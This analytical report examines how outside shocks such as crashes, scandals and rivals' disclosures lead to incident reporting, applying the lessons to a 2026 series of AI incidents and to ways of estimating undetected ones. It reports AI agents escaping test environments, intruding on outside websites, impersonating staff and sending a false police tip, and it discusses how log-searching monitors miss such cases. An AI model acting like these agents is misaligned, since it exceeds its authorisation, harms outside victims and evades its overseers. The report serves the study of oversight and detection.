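Most of the AI disclosures of 2026 followed someone else's bad news rather than a reporting rule. An outside shock is an event, such as a rival's incident, a press report or an accident, that a developer did not choose but that changes its reasons to look for incidents or to speak about them. Other industries have had many such shocks, and a few researchers have measured what companies do afterwards.

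### Four effects

A shock can lead other companies to search their records. It can make silence riskier, because outsiders start to suspect anyone who says nothing. It can also prompt victims, researchers and journalists to watch for similar events, and it can change the law. One shock may have all four effects, but each effect leaves different evidence.

| Effect of the shock | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
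|---|---|---|
| Others search | A company starts a search soon afterwards and finds incidents its staff did not know about | The company already knew about the incidents |
| Silence becomes costlier | A company publishes incidents it knew about before the shock | Known incidents stay unpublished |
| Outsiders watch | Victims and researchers report more, including about old events | Reports grow no faster than before |
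| The law changes | Reports begin when a duty takes effect and continue after the press loses interest | Reports fall as press coverage falls |

Outsiders can tell the first two effects apart if they know when the company learned of the incident. Companies seldom publish that date, so outsiders often have to infer it from other records.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in bad weather. According to *TWA 514's legacy*, by the pilots' association AOPA, a controller cleared the flight for its approach without giving an altitude. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet immediately, and the plane hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

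Accident investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had recently started an internal programme that let crews report safety problems anonymously, according to NASA, and its pilots had used it. The airline quickly warned its other crews, but nobody told other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a chapter from the US National Academies.

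The warning may also have reached the FAA. AOPA reports in another article that United said it had told the agency that its crews found the wording of approach clearances confusing. Linda Connell, who later ran ASRS, said the FAA's answer was that it "didn't know what to do with the information". If so, the FAA didn't pass the warning on because it had no routine way to do so.

The crash led the FAA to set up a national reporting programme in the spring of 1975, but it received no reports in its first six months. NASA took over in 1976, and pilots began to use the scheme once they could report to an agency that didn't issue their licences. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records growth since then from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. Air traffic grew much less over the same period. The same crash prompted both programmes, so although it created the opportunity for reporting,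 whether anyone reported depended on the design of the channel.

### Firestone tyres

In the 1990s the tread on some Firestone tyres tended to peel off at speed, mostly on Ford Explorers, which could then roll over. Several parties had part of the evidence. Injured drivers sued, and the companies settled many cases confidentially. In 1998 a researcher at the insurer State Farm noticed a cluster of claims and told NHTSA, which did not act. Ford began replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999 without telling NHTSA, because US law did not require it to report foreign recalls. The New York Times later reported that some plaintiffs' lawyers had spotted the pattern by 1996 but kept quiet because they feared an official inquiry would find no defect and weaken their cases.

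The clearest historical example of a shock leading outsiders to notice and report problems is the Firestone tyre case. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had received 46 complaints about the tyres in the nine years before a Houston television station reported on them on 7 February 2000. By early September it had about 1,400. The tyres can't have become that much more dangerous in seven months, so most of the increase must have come from people who now knew what had happened to them and whom to tell.

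Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres in August 2000, and NHTSA eventually linked 271 US deaths to the tyres. President Clinton signed the TREAD Act on 1 November that year. The act required carmakers to report foreign recalls and led to the early-warning data they now send NHTSA every quarter.

### TEPCO's inspection records

Kei Sugaoka inspected reactors in Japan for a subsidiary of General Electric, a contractor to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). In 1989 he found serious cracks in a component at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and he later said TEPCO had wanted the evidence edited out of the inspection video. He wrote to the Japanese government in the summer of 2000. Officials took two years to investigate, and they let TEPCO learn his name.

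On 29 August 2002 the nuclear regulator announced 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection records at TEPCO's plants. The company's president and chairman resigned, and by the following April TEPCO had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. The regulator also told other nuclear operators to review their own records. In September, Chubu Electric and Tohoku Electric admitted that they too had found cracks and not reported them.

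These admissions look like the clusters that economists predict when one company's bad news makes other companies' silence suspicious, but the regulator had ordered the reviews, so the other utilities may simply have been obeying. Some of their staff had known about the cracks for years, so the companies were disclosing withheld information more than discovering something new.

The reviews of 2002 concentrated on inspection records and missed a more serious event, an accidental chain reaction at Hokuriku Electric's Shika plant in June 1999. Control rods had slipped out of place during maintenance, and managers covered up the accident. It stayed secret for more than four years after the TEPCO scandal. It came out in March 2007, after a separate scandal over falsified data at dams had led the government to order every power company to search its records again. That search found more than 10,000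 irregularities at power plants of all kinds.

### How companies react to a rival's bad news

Earnings warnings are announcements that profits will fall short of expectations. In *Within-industry timing of earnings warnings*, Tse and Tucker (2010) used duration analysis, which estimates how likely a company is to issue a warning at each point in time if it has not already done so. They found that companies speed up their warnings after others in their industry issue one. They tested for other causes of this clustering, such as an event that hurts the whole industry, and concluded that most of it was herding. A manager looks less responsible for bad news when announcing it just after a competitor does.

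An AI developer could gain in the same way by announcing an intrusion a week after a rival announces a worse one. But a company that misses its profit forecast has to publish its results within weeks, so a warning affects only the timing of the news. A developer can often keep an incident secret permanently, and Tse and Tucker's result doesn't show that a rival's announcement would lead the developer to disclose it.

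*The effect of stock price on discretionary disclosure* (Sletten, 2012) comes closer to that question. Sletten studied what managers do after a competitor restates its accounts (corrects figures it has already published). Investors often respond by lowering their valuation of the whole industry, so a company's shares can fall for reasons unrelated to its own news. Sletten found that such falls prompted managers to release forecasts they had been withholding, which would have disappointed investors at the old share price but looked good at the lower one. This fits the disclosure models, but neither the finding nor the models give a reason to expect disclosure from a firm whose news is still worse than outsiders assume.

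Hail, Wang and Zhang (2024) found that companies in 33 countries between 2004 and 2019 were more likely to make voluntary disclosures, and made them sooner, after extreme movements in their share price. The researchers treat these movements as a sign that investors have become less certain. This is weaker evidence about how companies respond to rivals' incidents, because a company's own news can also cause an extreme price movement.

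Pressure can also make disclosures vaguer. Li and Zhang (2015), in *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior, and Management Forecast Precision*, studied an SEC experiment that lifted some limits on short selling for a test group of companies. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so these companies could expect a harsher response to bad news. Their managers made bad-news forecasts less precise, for instance by giving a wide range instead of a single figure. The SEC chose the test group almost at random, so the pressure itself probably caused the change. OpenAI's vague reference in August to what its agents had done on the German wiki may be a similar case.

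The company at the centre of a scandal may disclose less even while its rivals disclose more. *Restatement disclosures and management earnings forecasts* compares companies that had restated their accounts with similar companies that had not. The restating companies became less likely to issue quarterly forecasts, and the forecasts they did issue were less precise. They had reason to say more to repair their reputations, but they seem to have cared more about avoiding further mistakes.

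One company's disclosure of misconduct can encourage misconduct at its rivals. Companies became more likely to start misreporting their profits after another company in their industry announced a restatement, according to a study described by the American Accounting Association. America Service Group, a healthcare provider, revealed that it had manipulated almost $2.5 million of earnings over five years, and within two and a half months three others in its industry had begun doing the same. The study found no such effect when the first company had been punished by the SEC or through investors' lawsuits. Other AI developers will have noticed what happened to OpenAI after it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, and their conclusions will depend partly on how the lawsuits and inquiries end.

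### Whether public warnings produce more reports

Drug regulators have long assumed that a public warning about a side effect makes doctors and patients report it more often, which they call stimulated reporting. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, tested this on 100 drugs that the FDA had issued alerts about. They compared the number of reports in the two quarters before and after each alert, and in the four quarters before and after.

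Reports about a drug may rise even without an alert as more people take it. For 43 of the drugs, the researchers therefore also measured the change around a sham alert, set at an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. In addition, they looked at 61 pairs of a drug and the side effect named in its alert.

| Comparison | Real alerts followed by a rise | Sham alerts followed by a rise | Median change, real | Median change, sham |
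|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, two quarters | 21 of 43 | 25 of 43 | 1% | 9% |
| All reports, four quarters | 24 of 43 | 28 of 43 | 5% | 30% |
| Named side effect, two quarters | 26 of 61 | 25 of 61 | −3% | 0% |
| Named side effect, four quarters | 30 of 61 | 49 of 61 | −4.8% | 59.3% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, and it is more likely to come from the timing of the sham alerts than from real alerts reducing reporting. The four quarters after a sham alert ended just before the real one. Reports of the side effect were probably rising in that period, which may be why the FDA issued an alert. The comparison could therefore hide a modest increase after real alerts. Four of the five researchers worked for AdverseEvents, a company that analysed these reports and had an interest in showing that publicity doesn't distort them.

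Still, a large and general effect would have been hard to miss. A study of 16 later FDA warnings, from 2010 to 2015, used a different method and had a similar result. The odds that a report concerned the side effect in question at least doubled after four of the warnings, but the rest showed no consistent pattern. Hoffman and colleagues cite one exception, a large increase in reports of muscle breakdown among people taking statins after an alert about one statin.

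Since 2013, European regulators have put a black triangle on the leaflets of medicines under additional monitoring, as a standing reminder to report adverse reactions. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) followed 11 medicines for a year before and a year after they were given this status. None had an immediate rise in reports. Reports rose gradually for two, by 10% and 13% a month, and fell for three others. In a related survey, 88% of respondents said they would report a reaction to a medicine with the triangle, but only 37% of those who had reported one said that the medicine's status had influenced them.

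These results suggest that a routine official notice has little effect on reporting and that Firestone was unusual. It involved deaths, television coverage and a product that owners could easily check. The Hugging Face breach also had press coverage, but the owner of a small website can't easily check whether an AI agent has visited.

There is little direct evidence on how fast a shock's effect on reporting fades. Hoffman and colleagues found that reports rose by at least 50% for 7 of the 43 drugs over two quarters and for 12 over four, but the figures for sham alerts were identical, so there was no clear effect to track over time. The two increases that Segec and colleagues found were gradual, and the study ended after a year. Historical cases give only a rough guide. Other Japanese utilities made their first admissions within weeks of the TEPCO scandal, but the next large batch came only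 after a new scandal and a new government order. ASRS, by contrast, was still growing two decades after the crash that led to it.

### July to October 2026

The table lists the main AI incidents that became known in these months. "Named" means that whoever disclosed the incident said an outside event prompted them to do so. Lags run from the start of the incident, and several are approximate because the exact date is not public.

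| Incident | Discloser | Trigger | Incident began | Disclosed | Lag | Press enquiry first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | Its own monitoring | 11 July | 16 July | 5 days | No |
| OpenAI's role in it | OpenAI | Internal alert, then a match with Hugging Face's records | 11 July | 21 July | 10 days | No |
| Three Claude intrusions | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure (named) | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months | No |
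| Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in a government test | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Not stated | 4 August | Unknown | None known |
| Earlier contact with Hugging Face | OpenAI | Investigation of the July breach | 13 May | 26 August | 105 days | None known |
| German wiki | Researchers and Reuters; OpenAI confirmed | Researchers' search | May | 4 September | 3 to 4 months | Yes |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | Anthropic | Gathering records for METR (named) | January | 9 September | 7 to 8 months | None known |
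| Gemini breach | Google | Probably a warning from Irregular | About May | September | About 4 months | Unclear |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a private notice | OpenAI's own review | 19 June | 10 September | 83 days | None known |
| Activity at 55 organisations | Asymmetric Security | Reports of government breaches (named) | March | 1 October | Up to 7 months | No |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | The police | Notice from Anthropic | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days | None known |
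| Visa applications | Anthropic and the State Department | Anthropic's review | May to August, though accounts differ | 9 October | 1 to 5 months | None known |
| Georgia vote totals | Axios; Anthropic confirmed | A source | Not stated | 25 October | Unknown | Yes |

Anthropic's July review is the best evidence that the shock made other companies search for incidents. Anthropic found incidents dating back to April, but it did not start looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and it reviewed the same kind of test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concludes that a company can have evidence of an incident in its logs for months without knowing it. The firm goes too far when it writes that the affected companies failed to spot the activity in both cases, since Hugging Face caught its own intruder. But it is right that an outside event prompted Anthropic to read records it already had.

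One disclosure often led to another. Anthropic's July review led to METR's investigation, which led to the discovery of the fourth intrusion and a wider search. The Philadelphia police learned of their false tip at the end of this chain, 11 weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Outsiders widened their searches in the same way, from the German wiki to other sites and from the government breaches to Asymmetric's list of 55 organisations.

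There is less evidence that the shock made it harder for developers to stay silent. The testing company Irregular told four developers about breaches in late July, at the height of the publicity, yet Google said nothing until September. OpenAI officials knew about the German wiki for weeks before Reuters wrote about it. In both cases where a press enquiry clearly preceded disclosure, the developer already knew about the incident. A rival's disclosure seems to have been enough to make developers look for incidents, but some incidents they already knew about were published only after a journalist got involved. Two cases can't establish a rule, and there are counterexamples. Anthropic, for example, published its October batch within about two weeks of finding the cases, apparently without pressure from a journalist.

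The long lags were probably due more to slow detection than to secrecy. For the false police tip, and probably for the Medicare breach, most of the delay came before the developer found the incident. The only short lags were in the Hugging Face breach, where the victim was watching.

Of the 13 disclosures, three fall in July, two in August, four in September and four in October, so they don't decline over the period. This doesn't show that the original shock's effect lasted three months, because every large disclosure acted as a new shock. OpenAI and Anthropic were also still reviewing old records in October, so some later disclosures could have come from searches that began in the summer.

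### Other explanations

AI agents became more capable during 2026, and more capable agents can probably get into more places they shouldn't. That helps explain why there were incidents to disclose, but not why incidents that began in January, April, May and June all became public after the middle of July. The table isn't enough to fully settle this because it contains only disclosures from July onwards. A better test would be to count what the same developers disclosed in the first half of the year and compare the number of incidents per thousand test runs from month to month, which the developers have the figures to do.

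Better monitoring explains some of the cases. An alert at OpenAI helped connect its agents to Hugging Face, and AI models that can read millions of transcripts made Anthropic's large search possible. But if better monitoring were the main cause, developers should have been catching new incidents quickly. Claude sent the false police tip five days before Anthropic began its review, and the company still took more than two months to find it. The shock also led to some of the better monitoring, so the two explanations overlap.

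New legal duties explain the timing less well. California's law had been in force since January without producing a visible series of disclosures. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after Anthropic had searched its transcripts and published the results. Reports made under these duties are also confidential, so they don't directly make incidents public. The duties may still have had an indirect effect, because a developer that has told a regulator about an incident gains less from hiding it from everyone else.

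Anthropic's plan to sell shares gave it a strong reason to publish what it knew. It disclosed all four intrusions and the October batch before it released its registration statement on 26 October. But the plan doesn't explain when the search began, because Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, seven weeks before it looked for intrusions in its test records. The plan also doesn't explain the disclosures by Google or the UK AI Security Institute. It may have led Anthropic to publish fuller accounts sooner once it had started looking.

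The Hugging Face breach very probably prompted Anthropic's July search, as Anthropic says it did, and through that search led to several later discoveries. It plausibly prompted other developers to look too, but the evidence is weaker because they have not said what made them look or when they first knew of their incidents.

### The costs of relying on shocks

A shock can help only after someone has suffered or narrowly escaped an incident and the right people have noticed. If the agents that entered Hugging Face had instead entered a company with no security team, OpenAI might not have traced the breach to its own models that month, and Anthropic would have had no disclosure to react to. United's pilots reported their near miss, but the industry learned about the danger only after 92 people had died.

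After a shock, companies tend to search for more incidents of the same kind. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a hacking test, so Anthropic first checked its own hacking tests for internet access. This was a sensible place to begin, but the police tip and the visa applications were outside those tests. The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2002, when Japanese utilities reviewed their inspection records but left the chain reaction at Shika undisclosed.

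Laws passed after a shock can be just as specific. The TREAD Act required new cars to warn drivers about low tyre pressure and required NHTSA to revise its tyre standards. The early-warning data collected under the Act covered many other parts of the car, but NHTSA missed faulty ignition switches that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags in some General Motors cars. GM began recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

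The AI Kill Switch Act shows the same tendency. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, with Representative Nathaniel Moran as co-sponsor. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company that refused an emergency shutdown order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Nobody could have used this power in time to stop the attack, even though it looks like the obvious answer to an escaped agent. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after they had left. Moran's own bill on incident reporting, introduced in June before the breach, would address that problem more directly.

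Outside shocks are least useful for revealing incidents without a visible victim. Every incident in the 2026 table involves a website, company or government office outside the developer, where someone could complain or ask questions. When an agent exploits a fault in its developer's own sandbox or deletes internal records, no outsider has a reason to call a journalist. Developers are more likely to find such cases if they search on a fixed schedule, even when no rival has made the news.

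## Estimating how many incidents remain hidden

Nobody can directly count the incidents missing from the 2026 disclosures. Researchers who study fraud, disease and wildlife face the same problem, and some of their methods would work for AI incidents.

### What a count of incidents measures

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, distinguish three factors that a count of reported incidents mixes together:

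reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers run a million agent tasks a month, one in 10,000 causes an incident, and 10% of incidents become public. That makes 100 incidents and 10 public reports a month. A year later, developers run two million tasks a month, one in 20,000 causes an incident, and journalists and volunteers bring 30% of incidents to light. There are still 100 incidents a month, but 30 now become public. Someone who saw only the reports would think the problem had tripled, although the risk per task had halved.

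### The public databases

The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828 by mid-November 2026, compared with about 1,200 incidents thirteen months earlier. People submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors combine those about the same event into one entry. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told TIME that the growth partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. He said journalists cover only some incidents, and people don't submit all of those to the database.

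The total also depends on where the editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added from May to July, up from 109 in the roundup for the previous three months. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. After reports of fake election videos there, Atherton searched earlier local press coverage for cases that foreign media had missed. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. According to the AI Incident Database, limits in its data collection reduced the number of reports it took in during 2022.

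Very few developers accepted the database's invitation to add their own accounts of incidents, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) also found a lack of reporting by developers and by the organisations that use their systems. Some recent entries do come directly from victims. Incident 1828, for example, is based on a report by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents that the testing company Trajectory Labs was running in late October tried to exploit Epoch's website and impersonated its staff.

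*How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes a tracker that held 1,600 incidents in mid-November. The tracker sorts incidents by cause and severity but takes all of them from the AI Incident Database, so its total can't serve as an independent check on that database's count.

The OECD's monitor is more than ten times as large, with about 19,533 incidents and hazards by early December, according to the OECD. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and that language models decide which events qualify. The monitor counts hazards broadly. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development on 12 September, OECD's *AIM* listed the call as a hazard twice. Duplicates are hard to avoid because the software attaches articles to an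 event for only four days, after which new coverage may become a separate entry.

The monitor gained about 1,900 entries between mid-September and early December, or roughly 24 a day, but this rate mostly reflects the volume of news. The OECD also points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share drops when journalists write more about AI companies' finances or products, so the decline isn't reassuring.

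California offers a rare way to test press-based counts, because companies that test driverless cars there must report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports, month by month, with the driverless-car entries in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing two months for news to appear raised it to 0.20. A statistical search for sudden changes found five in the official record, only two of which appeared in the database.

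The comparison somewhat exaggerates the database's weakness, because its entries included crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas supervised by a human. Still, the press record was a poor guide even to crashes, which happen on public roads in front of witnesses. It is probably a worse guide to incidents such as an AI agent logging in to someone's server unnoticed.

The researchers also divided the database's incidents by the miles driverless cars had driven in California. The number of incidents stayed flat, while the rate per million miles fell, though not by enough to rule out chance. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to miles is the number of runs, which developers know but seldom publish.

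### Estimating a total from two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two lists of incidents.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two teams separately search the internet for websites that AI agents have misused. Team A finds 18 sites and Team B finds 12, of which nine are on both lists. Team A therefore found nine of Team B's 12 sites, or 75%. If Team A also found 75% of all the sites that exist, its 18 sites imply a total of 24:

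total = (18 × 12) / 9 = 24

Together, the teams know of 21 different sites, so about three remain hidden. The estimate is rough because the lists are short. If the lists had seven sites in common instead of nine, the estimated total would have been about 31.

The calculation assumes that a site on Team A's list is no more likely than any other site to be on Team B's. This fails if both teams search the same way. Suppose there are 40 sites, and the agents left a recognisable phrase on 24 of them. Both teams search for that phrase, so neither can find the other 16. Team A finds 18 of the 24 and Team B finds 12, with nine in common. The formula again gives 24, which is the number of sites with the phrase but leaves out 40% of the total. If the teams had used unrelated methods, their lists would have shared only about five sites, and the estimate would have been close to 40.

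The estimate will instead be too high if the teams agree to search different parts of the internet, or if they describe the same site differently and nobody matches the descriptions, because the overlap will then be too small.

The investigators who searched for OpenAI's agents in September 2026 published totals but not full details of how their lists overlapped, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly. They also mostly looked for the same clues from the German wiki, so their agreement on a core group of sites is weak evidence of how many others exist.

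The best pair of lists would come from sources that miss incidents for different reasons. A developer can miss an incident because a transcript is missing or a monitor misreads it, while outsiders miss incidents when an agent leaves no public trace. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of possible unauthorised access, and Asymmetric Security has a list of 55. If a neutral party compared the two lists and found, say, 44 of Asymmetric's 55 on OpenAI's, that would suggest OpenAI had found about 80% of the affected organisations. The comparison would first require a common definition of an affected organisation.

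Even then, the estimate would leave out incidents that neither source could have found, such as those where the agent left no public trace and nobody kept the transcript. The public databases have a similar problem. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on the press, so comparing them could at best estimate how many incidents journalists have covered.

### The Arthur Andersen study

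Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest American accounting firms and audited about a fifth of the country's large listed companies. It collapsed after an accounting scandal broke in late 2001 at one of its clients, the energy company Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for similar scandals.

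*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used this sudden scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could have exposed these frauds but not deterred them.

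Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9% of the companies in each group were committing fraud. If the scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients, 9% of them would get caught. If only 3% of the other companies got caught, ordinary scrutiny must be finding a third of all fraud:

detection rate = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

The researchers calculated this ratio for several kinds of misconduct.

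| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud in general | 63 | 47% |
| Cases the SEC acted on | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the top two rows, because new auditors were most likely to catch those kinds of misconduct. Most of the cases are corrected accounts, and a correction doesn't prove that anyone intended to deceive. "A third of frauds are detected" is therefore a slightly loose summary, because the result is mainly about misstated accounts.

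The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies before the collapse, which Enron gives some reason to doubt. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Some indicators counted only detected frauds, which would be little help if Andersen was bad at catching them. Others didn't depend on detection because they estimated the risk of manipulation from the companies' accounts. The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups.

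To get an exact figure, the researchers also had to assume that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, which it almost certainly didn't. If it exposed only 80%, the normal detection rate would be about 27% instead of 33%. Enron also made people more suspicious of companies that Andersen had never audited, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. For both reasons, the study probably understates how much fraud stays hidden. However, nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections to accounts that were merely debatable, which would make the study overstate hidden fraud.

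The studies of unreported drug reactions compared intensive searches with ordinary reporting in the same way.

### An equivalent test for AI developers

The one-third figure doesn't carry over to AI, where the incidents, the records and the people looking are different. A similar test would need a group of developers or test runs that came under intense scrutiny for reasons unrelated to its number of incidents. It would also need a comparable group under ordinary scrutiny, the date each incident began, and a single definition of an incident.

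The Hugging Face breach doesn't meet these conditions. It made people more suspicious of every major developer at once, and most suspicious of OpenAI, which was already known to have had an incident. The testing company Irregular looks more like Arthur Andersen. It worked for four developers, and after July all four had reason to re-examine the runs in its test environments. But at least some of those environments had an unintended open internet connection. Irregular's environments therefore probably produced more incidents than other companies' environments, so comparing the two would make ordinary monitoring look worse than it is.

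A regulator or an independent investigator could solve this by drawing transcripts at random from everything a developer has stored, examining them intensively, and checking which of the incidents the developer had already found. Unlike the fraud researchers, they wouldn't need a separate comparison group, because they can read a transcript as often as they like. If they found ten incidents and the developer had known about four of them, the developer's detection rate would be about 40%.

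The sample would have to be large, because only about one run in 23,500 involved an intrusion in Anthropic's July search. At that rate, a sample would need around 235,000 runs to include ten such runs on average. Several of those ten might belong to the same incident, as when Claude attacked one company in four separate runs. Language models could do most of the reading, and investigators could save effort by sampling more heavily from risky tests and adjusting the totals to correct for this. Intensive reading would miss some incidents too, so the real detection rate would probably be somewhat lower than the estimate.

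### How much a log search misses

Anthropic's July search found three of the four intrusions that the company knew about by September. The search caught at most 75% of all intrusions, because there may be others that nobody has found. If there were four more, it caught three out of eight.

Four cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of all the intrusions, finding three of them would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Capture–recapture doesn't help here because it assumes the two searches were independent, and the designers of the wider search already knew about all four cases. The wider search found all three of the July cases plus the fourth, so the formula gives a total of exactly four, with none left to find.

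Anthropic missed the fourth intrusion because it had left out the transcripts that contained it, and this reason is more informative than the percentage. A search finds an incident only if it includes the right transcript and recognises what happened in it. If it includes the transcripts for 90% of incidents and recognises 80% of those, it finds 72% overall. The July result is evidence of a coverage problem, but it provides almost no information about how often the search misread the transcripts it did include.

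Planting invented incidents among the real transcripts would measure both. Some should go into batches that staff believe are safe, to test coverage. Others should be hard to interpret, for example because claims that the surroundings are simulated appear throughout the model's output.

Suppose someone outside the search team plants 50 cases and the search finds 40. It missed 20% of them, but its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. If the same search found four real incidents, the best estimate of the total is 4 / 0.8, or five. Even if the search had found all 50 planted cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

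Developers should report a separate miss rate for each kind of incident, because an overall rate can hide a serious weakness. If a search found 24 of 25 planted cases involving internet access, but only five of 25 in which agents deleted files inside the developer's own network, its overall miss rate would be 42%. The rate would be 4% for the internet cases and 80% for the deletions. Developers should also remove the planted transcripts afterwards so that nobody mistakes them for real ones.

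Planted cases are also limited to what their writers can imagine, and they might not have thought of an incident like the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Incidents that outsiders discover first are a useful supplement because the developer didn't choose them. Whenever a victim reports one, the developer can check whether its own search had already flagged the transcript and add the result to a published tally.
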